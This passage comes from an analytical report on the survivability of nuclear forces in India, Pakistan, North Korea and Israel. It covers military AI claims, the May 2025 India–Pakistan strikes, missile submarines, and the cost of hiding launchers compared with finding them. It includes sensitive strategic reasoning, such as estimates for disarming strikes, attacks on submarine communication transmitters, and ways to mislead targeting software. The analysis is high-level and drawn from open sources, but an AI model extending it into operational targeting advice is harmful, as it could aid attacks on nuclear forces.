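India's forces have grown since Clary and Narang wrote, but many claims about its military AI concern plans. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) is a SIPRI survey of the evidence. *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig 2026) covers the weapons India used in May 2025. An article in South Asian Voices, a Stimson Center online magazine, lists several Indian purchases and proposals. The table combines these with Clary and Narang's figures for 2003 and 2018 and Kristensen and Korda's latest warhead estimate.

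| Capability | 2003 | 2018 | Since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (estimated) | 30–40 | 130–140 | 190 in January 2026 |
| Smallest detail visible to Indian satellite cameras | 5.8 m | 0.65 m | 52 more satellites planned over five years |
| Indian radar satellites | None | 2, showing details of about 1 m | No figure published in these sources |
| Range of best surveillance drone | 300 km | 1,000 km | Air force reportedly wants very high-altitude aircraft that can stand in for satellites |
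| Several warheads on one missile | No | In development | Tested on the Agni-V in March 2024 |
| Missile defence | None deployed | Russian S-400 on order | S-400 in use; Indian claims of ballistic missile intercepts unconfirmed |

With satellite images at a resolution of 5.8 metres, India could see an aircraft hangar but had almost no chance of recognising a launcher. At 0.65 metres, an analyst can tell one type of missile from another. More satellites, unlike sharper cameras, would shorten the gaps between pictures, but most of the 52 are still only planned.

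There is little evidence that AI helps India find nuclear weapons. Saalman found that Indian officials almost never discuss AI and nuclear forces together, and that Indian diplomats refused to talk to her about the subject. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and many other topics but does not contain the word "nuclear". Official announcements are mostly about guarding borders and fighting terrorism.

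Some of the more striking claims also have weak sources. Saalman reports that India uses AI to streamline missile production, but cites a defence blog's account of a laboratory director's remarks. She also writes that India's Rafale fighters have a French AI processor that handles aerial images up to 100 times faster than before. One of the reports she cites is about an upgrade from November 2024. She says deliveries of India's aircraft ended two years before that, so they may not have the upgrade. India's stealthy Ghatak combat drone is still in development.

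The South Asian Voices article leans towards advocacy. It describes India's "relentless attempts" to add AI to its surveillance and Pakistan's "balancing game", although both countries are buying similar technology. Pakistan's air force set up an AI centre in 2020 to automate threat recognition and combine data from different sensors. Saalman's survey doesn't cover Pakistan, and there is even less public evidence about what Pakistan's systems can do.

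### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India began Operation Sindoor. According to Ladwig, India hit nine sites on the first night and described them as militant bases. It did not attack Pakistan's air defences, probably to show its aims were limited, and seems to have lost at least two fighters.

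Over the next two days, India attacked radars with decoys and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. On 10 May it struck air bases and command sites across Pakistan. Its missiles damaged runways at Sargodha, an F-16 maintenance hangar at Jacobabad and a hangar for radar aircraft at Bholari. A ceasefire followed that evening.

Some of these strikes landed very close to Pakistan's nuclear force. Satellite images later confirmed hits on the entrances to underground complexes near the Murid and Sargodha air bases, and the Sargodha complex may hold part of the warhead stockpile. Ladwig found no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear weapons. An Indian air marshal said the air force had not targeted the Kirana Hills and did not know what was there. Kristensen and colleagues think an explosion at the site may have been unintentional.

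Pakistan could not have known this as the missiles landed. A conventional disarming strike might begin by blocking the entrances to a warhead store, and the United States and Israel later used the same method on Iran's missile tunnels. Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority on 10 May. The defence minister first played the meeting down, then said it had never happened.

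The war provides little evidence about whether India could find a mobile launcher, because nearly everything India hit was a building, a runway or a radar, and a radar reveals its position when it transmits. India used drones and satellites to check the damage. Outsiders later got useful confirmation when Pakistan's air force and military engineers advertised repair contracts that listed the bases needing work.

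India did not gain the control of the air over Pakistan that Israel and the United States had over Iran. Ladwig thinks it suppressed only enough of Pakistan's air defences to get its missiles through. If India tried to make Pakistani skies safe for drones, every launcher crew would have warning to leave its garrison.

Claims about AI in the war go well beyond the evidence. South Asian Voices says that AI targeting helped to strike cities and military installations, but names no target that AI found. It also calls Akashteer, an Indian air defence network, fully autonomous. In Ladwig's less dramatic account, Akashteer and a similar air force network combined radar, cameras, intercepted signals and civilian reports into one picture of the airspace, and old anti-aircraft guns and jammers then stopped many of the small drones.

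Missile defence also got a limited test. Pakistan launched perhaps 300 drones in its first large raid and 600 in the next, partly to make Indian radars switch on and reveal their positions. It fired short-range ballistic missiles on the last day. India claimed to have intercepted some, but no published figures allow an estimate of how many nuclear missiles it could stop.

### What both armies have done since

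According to Tasleem's *How the Bomb Failed to Deliver Security in Pakistan*, the war led Pakistan to emphasize conventional military power more. In August 2025 the government announced an Army Rocket Force Command to run conventional missiles. The command could make nuclear war less likely if it allows Pakistan to answer an Indian strike without using the Nasr.

Kristensen and colleagues believe that all of Pakistan's nuclear-capable launchers can also fire conventional missiles, and the new rocket force command will put more missile lorries on the same roads. That would give India more vehicles to check in a disarming strike. In a conventional war, India would want to destroy the rocket force's launchers and might hit a nuclear one by accident. Pakistan might then think that India had begun to disarm it.

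India seems to be preparing for deeper and faster conventional strikes. According to South Asian Voices, India has declared that it will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. Clary and Narang described an 800-kilometre BrahMos missile, advertised by India in 2018, that could hit Khuzdar from about 500 kilometres inside India's border, much farther from Pakistan's short-range missiles. Ladwig urges armed forces in the region to link surveillance and weapons closely enough to hit fleeting targets. He considers it an open question whether India will fight its next war like this one.

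A network that could destroy a conventional rocket launcher within minutes of spotting it could do the same to a nuclear launcher. India could therefore build most of what it needed for a disarming strike without planning one.

Pakistan is also trying to make its airspace more dangerous for Indian aircraft. It plans to buy 40 Chinese J-35 stealth fighters and says China has offered it HQ-19 air defence missiles and KJ-500 radar aircraft. If these systems arrive and work well, India will find it harder to keep a Heron drone over a depot. This may protect Pakistan's launchers more than extra warheads would.

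### Looking for India's missiles

India has more room to hide its 88 land-based launchers, because it is about four times as large as Pakistan. How much of that room it can use depends on the range of each missile. The Prithvi-II can fly only 250 to 350 kilometres, so it has to be near the border to hit much in Pakistan, and Pakistan's short-range missiles can reach it there. The Agni-III has a range of 3,200 kilometres, which is too short to reach Beijing from Delhi, so India would have to fire it from the north-east. The newer Agni-V can fly more than 5,000 kilometres, which would let India threaten Beijing from almost anywhere in the country.

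General Khalid Kidwai, who used to run Pakistan's nuclear forces and now advises its National Command Authority, said in 2023 that Pakistan's missiles left "no place for India's strategic weapons to hide". He was talking about range. Pakistan developed the 2,750-kilometre Shaheen-III partly to reach Indian islands in the eastern Indian Ocean. Being able to reach any part of India does not help Pakistan find a launcher there.

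China is better equipped to search for launchers. Saalman reports that in 2022 it fitted one of its Jilin-1 satellites with AI that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. Another Chinese satellite used AI to track an American aircraft carrier, and a third, with radar and AI processors, photographed the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. Processing images in orbit could save minutes in a hunt for launchers.

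A launcher is much harder to find than any of these. An aircraft carrier is more than 300 metres long and sails on open water, and a naval base doesn't move. The 95 per cent figure was reported without details of the test, and precision falls when the target is rare. If India had a million heavy lorries and the software mistook one in 10,000 for a launcher, it would report 100 false launchers, more than the 88 real ones.

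China couldn't solve this by firing blindly. If each of its roughly 620 warheads had a yield of 300 kilotons and could wreck launchers over about 70 square kilometres, the entire arsenal would cover little more than 1 per cent of India. China also has less reason to attack India's nuclear forces than India has to attack Pakistan's. China and India have both promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and Sood notes that neither made nuclear threats after their border clashes in 2020.

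Chinese surveillance could matter more if Pakistan had access to it. Rahul Gandhi, the Indian opposition leader, raised the possibility that the two countries' systems had worked together in May 2025. South Asian Voices found no sign of shared operational systems or live data links at Pakistan's AI centre, though that doesn't rule out China passing on images in other ways. With up-to-date images of Indian garrisons, Pakistan could attack launchers that had not yet dispersed, but it would struggle to track them once they had.

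India's sealed canisters should help its missiles survive such an attack, because a launcher that already carries its warhead can leave its garrison without waiting for a delivery from a depot. But Clary and Narang point out that the old system also gave Pakistan some warning, because India would have had to move and assemble its weapons before using them. With the warheads already attached, India could prepare a nuclear strike with few outward signs.

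## New missile submarines in narrow seas

India, Pakistan and North Korea are also trying to hide nuclear weapons at sea, where Israel probably put some long ago. Most of these boats are harder to hide than British and French ones because their short-range missiles tie them to small patrol areas, often close to hostile aircraft. India can avoid much of this problem with a longer-range missile. Israel's boats are fairly safe because Iran has almost no means of hunting them.

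### How enclosed water changes the search

The East Sea, or Sea of Japan, covers about a million square kilometres, a tenth of the Atlantic patrol area in the earlier examples, so the same number of hunters would find a submarine there about ten times as fast. An opponent could also wait at the exits, because a submarine can leave an enclosed sea only through a few straits. North Korean boats can leave the East Sea to the south only between South Korea and Japan.

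Coastal water is often shallow, so sound bounces between the surface and the seabed and weakens each time, while trawlers and merchant ships add noise. This shortens the range of passive sonar, and active sonar picks up echoes from rocks and wrecks. But the submarine's crew also hears a hunter later, and in shallow water the submarine can't dive below the roughly 200 metres that lidar can reach. An attacker laying microphones needs only one layer on the seabed, rather than several at different depths.

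Machine learning probably helps submarine hunters more in narrow seas than in the open ocean. False contacts are a large part of what makes submarines hard to find near a coast, and a neighbour can record the local ferries, trawlers and wrecks for years and train software to filter them out. The benefit will vary, because sound conditions change with the seasons and software trained in one bay may work badly in the next.

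Nearby aircraft make the largest difference. The aircraft in the Atlantic example needed three hours to reach a contact and then had 2,400 square kilometres to search. An aircraft based 200 kilometres away arrives in about 15 minutes, when a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of only 17 square kilometres. A false alarm also wastes much less of the attacker's effort when checking it takes minutes.

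### Diesel-electric and nuclear boats

A diesel-electric submarine runs on batteries under water. The engine that recharges them needs air, so the boat must surface or raise a breathing tube called a snorkel. Some newer boats also have air-independent propulsion (AIP), which uses stored oxygen. A nuclear reactor needs no air. The endurance figures below are typical for slow patrols.

| | Diesel-electric | Diesel-electric with AIP | Nuclear |
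|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at low speed | Very quiet on battery, loud while recharging | Quiet on battery or AIP, loud while recharging | Pumps run constantly; depends heavily on design |
| Endurance under water | A few days | About two weeks | Months, until food runs out |
| Need to surface or snorkel | Every few days or more often | Only after the AIP runs out | None |
| High speed | For a few hours | For a few hours | For as long as needed |

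Peri (2026), in *The Coming of Age of India's Nuclear Triad*, considers diesel-electric boats best for the Indian Ocean because they can operate quietly and close to the coast. A country's first nuclear submarine may well be noisier, since quietening a reactor's machinery takes long practice, but navies keep their noise measurements secret.

Snorkelling is the diesel boat's main weakness. Suppose a boat snorkels for an hour a day, and a radar aircraft or satellite searches the area every six hours. Each day, there is a one in six chance that a search falls within that hour. If the radar detects the mast in one in ten of those searches, the chance of spotting the boat during a 30-day patrol is 40 per cent. If better recognition software raised the detection rate to three in ten, that chance would rise to 79 per cent. If the boat then used air-independent propulsion (AIP) for 14 of the 30 days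 and did not snorkel on those days, the chance would fall to 56 per cent.

Reactors also make submarines harder to follow. The power needed to push a submarine through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a battery that lasts three days at 5 knots would last less than three hours at 15. A diesel-electric boat can lie in wait for a nuclear one but can't keep up if it speeds away.

### What a longer missile does for India

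India's first missile submarine, INS Arihant, took nine years to go from launch to its first armed patrol. According to Peri, it was launched in 2009 and entered service in 2016, and the government announced the end of that patrol in November 2018. INS Arighaat followed in 2024 and INS Aridhaman in April 2026. A fourth, larger boat should enter service in 2027.

These submarines carry the K-15, a ballistic missile with a range of 750 kilometres. Peri calls the short range an urgent gap, because a submarine would have to go very close to an enemy's coast to fire the missile. Arighaat and Aridhaman can also carry the 3,500-kilometre K-4, which India has tested several times but not yet deployed.

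The table gives the approximate area of sea from which each missile could reach four cities. For the Chinese cities, the area includes only the Bay of Bengal, off India's east coast. The percentages are the chances that five hunting submarines would find the boat within a month, if each moves at 10 km/h and can hear it up to 3 km away on either side.

| Target | Patrol area with a 750 km missile | Patrol area with a 3,500 km missile |
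|---|---|---|
| Karachi | 650,000 square km (28%) | 12 million square km (2%) |
| Islamabad | None | 7 million square km (3%) |
| Chongqing | None | 2.2 million square km, almost the whole bay (9%) |
| Beijing | None | 300,000 square km (51%) |

An Indian submarine armed with the K-15 can threaten Karachi but not Islamabad, which is too far from any sea. The boats are now based at Visakhapatnam on the east coast, so to reach Karachi, one would have to sail about 3,500 kilometres around Sri Lanka and the tip of India, which takes more than two weeks at 5 knots. It would then have to patrol off Pakistan's main naval port.

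The K-4 missile makes the area from which a submarine can strike Karachi about 18 times larger. It would also let a submarine reach all of Pakistan from the Bay of Bengal, which would improve its chances of survival more than any likely reduction in its noise.

China is harder for India's submarines to target than Pakistan. India's K-4 missile could hit Chongqing from almost anywhere in the Bay of Bengal, but it could hit Beijing only from the north-eastern corner, off Bangladesh and Myanmar. Much of that corner is shallow, and it is less than half the size of the area from which a K-15 could hit Karachi. India is developing a 5,000-kilometre missile, the K-5, which could reach Beijing from anywhere in the bay.

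### Guarding the Bay of Bengal

A navy can protect its missile submarines by keeping them in a "bastion", a home sea that its ships, aircraft and sensors guard. The Bay of Bengal is the obvious choice for India, although the government does not publish where its submarines patrol. The bay's southern entrance, between Sri Lanka and Sumatra, is about 1,500 kilometres wide and hard to close. But a Chinese submarine coming from the Pacific would normally pass through one of a few straits in South-East Asia, where India and its partners could look for it.

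India is short of submarines that could check whether its missile submarines are being followed. It has 17 conventional boats, and according to Peri most are waiting for retirement. It expects to lease a nuclear attack submarine from Russia by 2028 for training, but the first one it builds will not be ready until 2036 or 2037. Until then, India can't use a nuclear attack submarine of its own for these checks, as Britain does. Diesel-electric boats and aircraft could do some of the checking near the base.

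China has at least six nuclear attack submarines, and Peri cites an American naval intelligence projection that it will have about 40 by 2035. Those boats could keep up with an Arihant, although China would want most of them in the Pacific. Chinese research and tracking ships also visit the Indian Ocean. One, Yuan Wang 5, called at a Sri Lankan port in 2022 despite Indian objections. Surveys of temperature, salinity and depth would help a navy predict how far away its sonar can detect a submarine, but they don't show that China has tracked an Indian missile boat.

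A bastion works only if its owner can combine the data from its sensors, and India may be weak at this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Modern Warfare*, the Indian naval officer Vikramaditya argues that India's rivals are structurally ahead in using data, and that India lacks the networks and common data standards its systems need to work together. He was writing as an advocate of reform, and about the armed forces in general. Saalman reports that India has worked on underwater drones for surveillance, strikes and use as decoys. Decoys may be the most useful of these in a bay, where a few drones imitating Arihant submarines could keep a small number of hunters busy.

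India's missile submarines do not seem to patrol often. Outside analysts think India may sometimes send out one boat with 12 warheads. These warheads are a recent addition, since SIPRI (2026) counted no deployed Indian warheads in January 2025. Aridhaman can carry twice as many missiles as the earlier boats, according to Business Today (2026). Loading it fully would put more warheads at sea, but they would still all be on one boat.

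The boats are in port for most of the year. India is building a new base for them, INS Varsha, near Rambilli, south of Visakhapatnam. Satellite images in IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* show nearly 30 tunnel entrances there. The rock would protect a submarine from blast and hide whether it was in port, but a collapsed entrance would trap it inside. Only a few of the entrances are likely to be large enough for a submarine, so an attacker would not need to hit them all.

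### Pakistan's cruise missile and its new boats

Pakistan has tested the Babur-3, a nuclear-capable submarine-launched cruise missile with a range of 450 kilometres, twice, in January 2017 and March 2018. South Asian Voices cites analysts who concluded from the video that the second missile was launched from a torpedo tube under water. Sial suggested in *Pakistan's Babur-3* that the French-designed Agosta-90B was the submarine most likely to carry the missile, but Pakistan had not announced its choice at the time.

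A submarine whose missiles have a range of 450 kilometres could hit Mumbai but not Delhi, which is about 900 kilometres from the nearest sea. To threaten Mumbai, it would have to stay within a half-circle of about 320,000 square kilometres off the city, where India's western fleet has its headquarters.

Pakistan's newer submarines are quieter and can stay submerged longer. The country is buying eight Hangor-class boats, an export version of China's Yuan class with air-independent propulsion, for an estimated $5 billion. Pasricha (2026), in *Pakistan’s first Chinese submarine set to boost naval capability*, reports that the first entered service on 30 April 2026 and that all four Chinese-built boats should be in service by 2028. Pakistan will build the other four.

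Pakistan has shown nothing that connects these submarines with nuclear weapons. In its first live firing, in September 2026, the Hangor launched an anti-ship cruise missile, according to Geo News' *Pakistan Navy's Hangor-class submarine conducts maiden live weapon firing* (2026). Pasricha describes the Hangor as an attack submarine. But if the Babur-3 fits a torpedo tube, Pakistan could perhaps adapt the missile to these boats without any change outsiders would notice.

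India would then have to treat every Hangor as a possible nuclear launcher. If three were at sea and India had a 30 per cent chance of finding each one, it would have only about a 3 per cent chance of finding all three. This uncertainty would help protect Pakistan against a disarming strike, but it would make a conventional war more dangerous, because India would hunt Pakistani submarines as warships and might unknowingly sink one carrying nuclear missiles.

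The boats could also threaten India's own missile submarines. *Pakistan rattles India with new Chinese-built stealth submarine* (Siow, 2026) describes the Hangor as a signal that Pakistan can again challenge India on its eastern side. A Hangor waiting outside Visakhapatnam would have a far better chance of hearing an Arihant than one searching the whole Bay of Bengal. The trip from Karachi is about 3,700 kilometres, or about 17 days at 5 knots, so the Hangor would probably have to snorkel on the way past India.

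### North Korea's launches and its unfinished reactor

North Korea has certainly fired missiles from underwater, but what launched them is less clear. The table uses Shephard Media's *North Korea fires ballistic missile from submarine*, Yang's *North Korea's Cruise Missile Unable to Launch from Submarine*, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires strategic cruise missiles, possibly from nuclear attack submarine* (2026).

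| Date | North Korea's claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | A ballistic missile from a submerged submarine | South Korean officials said it flew 590 km from near Sinpo |
| January 2024 | Cruise missiles from a submarine | Photographs show a missile leaving the water at a slant, which does not fit a vertical tube |
| October 2026 | Two types of submarine cruise missile | South Korea said one came from a vertical launcher and one from a torpedo launcher |

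A missile from a torpedo tube could leave the water at a slant, so Yang's evidence counts more against a vertical launch than against a launch from a submarine. Newdick's *North Korea's 'Hunchback' Submarine Makes First At-Sea Appearance For Missile Tests* (2026) names Hero Kim Kun Ok, a heavily modified Romeo-class boat of 1950s Soviet design, as the submarine in the 2026 test. North Korea calls it a "tactical nuclear attack submarine", but "nuclear" refers to its weapons, since the boat is diesel-electric. However, The New Indian Express' *North Korea says it tested cruise missiles* (2026) notes that Pyongyang did not say whether a real submarine had fired the missiles, and Yi calls the launch platform unconfirmed.

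South Korea's military said it had followed the October missiles from before launch until the end of their flight. If so, South Korean or American sensors were already monitoring the launch site, which would make a submarine that depends on hiding more vulnerable. But the military had not announced the launch before North Korea did, and it would not say which sensors it used.

The submarines' base is easy to watch. Hero Kim Kun Ok and the smaller 8.24 Yongung share a basin at Sinpo, on North Korea's east coast. In spring 2026, 38 North used commercial satellite images to track the smaller boat as it moved, probably into dry dock. One warhead on the basin could destroy both submarines if they were in port.

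Even in port, simple covers help hide submarines. On one image, 38 North could not tell whether the smaller boat was under an awning or somewhere else. CSIS reports that a canopy hid work on Hero Kim Kun Ok during about a year in dock. *Preparations to Demonstrate Submarine-Launched Nuclear Capabilities* (2026), published in April by SI Analytics, which sells satellite image analysis, predicted missile tests from the boat "in the near future". The October launch may have been what the paper predicted, but a warning six months ahead would be of little use to an attacker.

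North Korea's boats could stay near home and still hit most of South Korea. A missile with a range of 590 kilometres can reach Busan from Sinpo, but to reach Tokyo the submarine would have to cross much of the East Sea. But staying close to shore shrinks the search area. Ten hunters with the same speed and hearing as before would have an 87 per cent chance of finding a boat within a week in a coastal strip 500 kilometres long and 100 wide, compared with 35 per cent in a month across the whole East Sea. North Korean mines, patrol boats and coastal missiles would make the strip more dangerous to search, which is the main argument for hiding there.

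A nuclear-powered submarine could go much farther. South Korean intelligence believes the exterior of North Korea's first one is nearly complete but does not know whether the hull contains a working reactor, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's first nuclear-powered submarine in final construction stage, Seoul says* (2026). North Korea says the submarine is 8,700 tons. Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defence and Security Forum thinks reactor testing is imminent and that North Korea could try to bring the submarine into operation around mid-2027.

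That date looks optimistic for an armed patrol. North Korea launched Hero Kim Kun Ok in September 2023, and even this diesel-electric boat may have needed three years to fire its first missile. India took nine years from launching the Arihant to completing a patrol. Newdick (2026), in *North Korea’s First Nuclear Submarine In Final Stage Of Construction*, notes that North Korea has never publicly demonstrated a naval reactor. Russian help could speed up the work, but South Korea and the United States are still trying to find out whether Russia has provided any.

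### Israel's submarines and what stands behind them

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons or that it sends any to sea. Ynetnews' *Israel has 90 nuclear warheads* repeats a SIPRI estimate that lists F-15 and F-16I aircraft and Jericho ballistic missiles as carriers, and Dolphin-class submarines as possible carriers. Germany built the submarines, but the evidence for their nuclear cruise missiles comes from press reports and inference. It is also unclear whether the submarines normally sail with warheads, since outside analysts think Israel stores its warheads separately.

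Press reports since 2000 have put the missile's range at about 1,500 kilometres, citing a test in the Indian Ocean that Israel denied. If that range is right, an Israeli submarine in the Mediterranean could reach Tehran only from a strip of about 30,000 square kilometres off Lebanon, Syria and southern Turkey. It could reach many cities in western Iran from a larger area.

To get closer to Iran, a boat can go through the Suez Canal, where it has to travel on the surface in full view, or sail around Africa. The second route is more than 20,000 kilometres long and would take about seven weeks at 10 knots. Israel probably gains more from keeping the boats near home, unless the missile has a longer range than reported.

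Iran would struggle to find Israel's submarines even in such a small patrol area. Its own submarines are on the far side of Arabia, and it has no base from which patrol aircraft could search the eastern Mediterranean. AI would not help much, because Iran lacks the sensors to supply the data. Russia, Turkey and Egypt have navies that can operate there and would be better at finding the submarines, but none of them is likely to attack Israel's nuclear force.

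The boats are much easier to target in port, where several may be docked together, than at sea. Haifa is within range of Iran's ballistic missiles, which hit the city's oil refinery in June 2025.

Israel would still have its roughly 50 land-based missiles, which analysts believe it keeps in caves, and about 50 nuclear-capable aircraft. Destroying all of these with conventional weapons would be extremely difficult. If Iran fired 2,500 missiles, the top of the American estimate from November 2026, and one in nine got through, as in June 2025, about 280 would land. If half of such missiles fall within 50 metres of their aim point, and one has to land within 10 metres of a cave entrance to block it, Iran would block about eight entrances. Israel could dig those out, and its aircraft could attack the launchers while Iran was still firing.

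An attack on a few well-chosen targets, such as the suspected warhead depots, would be more worrying. A nuclear-armed Iran would also increase the danger, because one warhead could wreck a port or an air base. For now, Israel's submarines are mostly insurance against a future opponent that could hit everything on land.

### Who can fire a missile at sea

If a submarine on patrol is to retaliate after an attack on its country, it has to carry assembled warheads, and its crew has to be able to use them. The country can't keep those warheads in a depot, as Pakistan does on land and India long did.

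Pakistan is the furthest from deploying nuclear weapons at sea. If its Strategic Plans Division sent assembled warheads out on submarines, it would give up much of its physical control over them to a captain hundreds of kilometres away. It could keep the warheads ashore until a crisis, but each submarine would then have to load them in port just when India was watching most closely.

India seems to have accepted the loss of control, at least for one boat. StratNews Global reported that Zahir Kazmi, an adviser at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, said SIPRI's 2026 estimate vindicated his argument that India was abandoning its practice of keeping warheads and launchers apart. Kazmi has an interest in presenting India as the more dangerous side, and could use India's change to justify a similar one in Pakistan.

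Electronic locks can replace some of the lost control. The crew would need a code from the leadership before it could arm a warhead, so a captain could not start a war alone. But the code has to reach the submarine. Very low frequency radio, which navies use for this, penetrates only 10 or 20 metres of seawater, so the submarine has to come up or trail an antenna near the surface. The signal comes from a small number of large, fixed shore stations.

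An attacker could therefore disable a submarine force without finding any submarines. If a country has two transmitters and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, it has an 81 per cent chance of destroying both. A boat that can't fire without a code would then be useless unless an aircraft or a backup station could pass on the order. A boat whose captain already has the code could still retaliate, but after days without contact the captain would have to decide whether the country has been destroyed or the radio has failed.

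If a British missile submarine loses contact, its crew can rely on sealed letters from the prime minister and the navy's decades of practice. A navy on its first armed patrols lacks that experience, and none of the four countries has published its rules for a submarine that loses contact.

### Whether a weak submarine is worth having

A submarine that an enemy can probably find may still make a force safer if it fails for different reasons from the rest of the force. But moving warheads onto it can reduce the average number that survive. If North Korea moved ten warheads from ten mobile launchers, each with a 50 per cent chance of surviving, to one submarine with a 30 per cent chance, an average of three would survive instead of five.

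But the submarine might survive an intelligence breakthrough that exposed every launcher on land. If the chance of such a breakthrough is 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, the submarine reduces the risk of total loss from 10 to 7 per cent. A submarine with an 80 per cent chance of surviving would reduce it to 2 per cent. India's boats could plausibly have that chance in the Bay of Bengal once they carry the K-4, though nobody outside the two navies knows how well China could track them.

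The benefit depends on keeping the submarine at sea. If it spends 11 months of the year in port, it adds a target beside a known jetty and protects the force only during the remaining month. An attacker who could choose when to strike would wait for it to return to port. North Korea could send it out when a crisis began, but its enemies would see it leave and might think an attack was coming.

A new submarine can also divert trained crews and warheads from safer places. This matters less for India, whose 12 warheads at sea are about 6 per cent of its arsenal, than it would for North Korea, where ten warheads at sea would be about 17 per cent of the arsenal. If the submarine gets its warheads from the same depot as the land missiles, or its orders from the same headquarters, an attack on that depot or headquarters could disable both.

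## Can small powers afford to stay hidden?

Pakistan is paying roughly $625 million for each of its eight Hangor-class submarines. For the price of one, it could buy about 3,000 decoy lorries at $200,000 each. Which purchase protects its nuclear force better depends partly on how much India would have to spend in response.

One way to compare such purchases is to divide the attacker's cost of covering one more hiding place by the defender's cost of creating it. If a $1 million shed costs the attacker another $10 million in satellites or missiles, the ratio is ten, which favours the defender. A much richer attacker can still win at that ratio, since an annual defence budget of $800 billion is 80 times the size of a $10 billion one.

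At current prices, the ratio between the cost of hiding launchers and the cost of finding them strongly favours a small power hiding from a neighbour. It is much less favourable against a superpower that already has the satellites.

### The price of one more shed

Suppose a launcher travels at 40 km/h along 300 kilometres of road, and its crew moves it between sheds only while no radar satellite is overhead. If the gap between satellites is 30 minutes, the sheds can be at most 20 kilometres apart, so the defender needs 15 sheds. If the attacker cuts the gap to five minutes, the sheds can be at most 3.3 kilometres apart, and the defender needs 90. At an assumed $1 million each, the 75 extra sheds cost $75 million.

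The attacker would need about six times as many satellites. MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated attempts to track mobile launchers from space and concluded that this would take at least 50 radar satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. If 50 extra satellites cost $300 billion, the attacker would spend 4,000 times as much as the defender. If AI cut the price of satellites by 90 per cent, the attacker would still spend 400 times as much.

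Sheds no longer hide a mobile launcher once a satellite is always overhead, because the attacker can watch it drive from one shed to the next. The United States plans to start launching satellites in 2028 that can follow moving vehicles. Because satellites pass over many countries, using them against North Korea as well as China would cost the United States very little extra. India would have to buy most of such a system itself, and MacDonald's estimate of the price is several times India's annual defence budget.

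### What each measure does to the search

The table lists a defender's main options. Many of the attacker's responses come from Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), which analyzes how AI might help a superpower disarm its rivals.

| Measure | Step it disrupts | Cost to the defender | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting or sheltering when satellites pass | Finding | Little money, but less freedom to move | More satellites, or dummies that look like radar satellites |
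| Radio silence | Finding | Little money, but slower reports and orders | Cameras and radar |
| Covered roads | Finding and tracking | Weeks or months of building | Lasers that detect exhaust gas; hidden ground sensors |
| Jamming radar | Finding and tracking | Jammers, plus decoy jammers, since a jammer reveals its own position | Optical satellites |
| Decoys | Identifying and checking | A lorry and crew for each | Better recognition software, or more missiles |
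| Misleading the attacker's software | Identifying | Planning and discipline | Spies and other sensors |
| Random or faster driving | Tracking | Fuel, wear and accidents | Constant coverage |
| More launchers | Striking | A missile, vehicle and crew for each | More missiles and interceptors |
| A second type of force | Every step | Often billions of dollars | A separate search |

Stopping hides a launcher from radar that detects movement. Another kind of space radar has a narrow field of view, according to the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, so the attacker has to know roughly where to point it.

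The defender can cover a road with a frame hung with metal mesh fine enough to block radar and opaque fabric to block cameras. Ukraine has used mesh tunnels against drones. At an assumed $200,000 a kilometre, covering 300 kilometres would cost $60 million. An attacker who couldn't see inside would need about 80 nuclear weapons of 20 kilotons each to destroy the whole length. That is more than 40 per cent of India's arsenal but only a small part of America's.

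The attacker could then develop satellites that detect exhaust seeping through the mesh. The defender could seal and ventilate the tunnel or run launchers on electricity, but would end up with something like the costly shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned. Pimpale argues that mobile launchers lose much of their value at this point, because a cheap force that could go anywhere has become expensive and fixed. The objection is fair, but mesh and fabric are already available, and no satellite exhaust detector can yet find a single lorry.

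Decoys make the attacker spend more on missiles. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and adds 150 decoys at $200,000 each. If the attacker can't tell the decoys from the launchers, it needs 150 more missiles. At an assumed $2 million each, those missiles cost $300 million, compared with $30 million for the decoys, though the defender also needs 150 more crews.

Better software would reduce the number of missiles the attacker needs, but it would risk rejecting real launchers as decoys. If it correctly rejected 90 per cent of the decoys and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the launchers, the attacker would save 135 missiles but leave two or three launchers untargeted on average. There would be only an 8 per cent chance that it had targeted them all. An attacker might accept this for damage limitation, but for a disarming strike it would have to hit the decoys too.

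The defender can also influence what the attacker's software learns. If launchers always travel with the same three escort vehicles in peacetime, the software may come to identify launchers by their escorts, and crews could then leave the escorts behind in a war. This would cost almost nothing, but the attacker may have other sources of intelligence, and there seem to be no published tests of such tricks against a military targeting system.

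Earlier studies also tend to find that the hider has the advantage. MacDonald found that space radar was vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available. Li, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that American radar satellites could keep track of China's DF-31 launchers if crews took fairly simple precautions, but warned that the United States might still destroy the launchers with its huge arsenal.

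### How AI could reverse the ratio

Pimpale argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that a country with a large lead in AI could reverse these cost comparisons by the mid-2030s. His example is missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, building missiles is the better investment. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, interceptors become the better investment.

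He expects the savings to come from office work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. AI could do most of this work. It could also make parts cheaper. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand, because the cost of design and testing is spread over few units.

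The leading country could then afford radar satellites to find launchers, better sensors to find submarines, and interceptors to stop any missiles that survived its first strike. The other side could build more launchers, but each would cost more than the leader would spend to defeat it.

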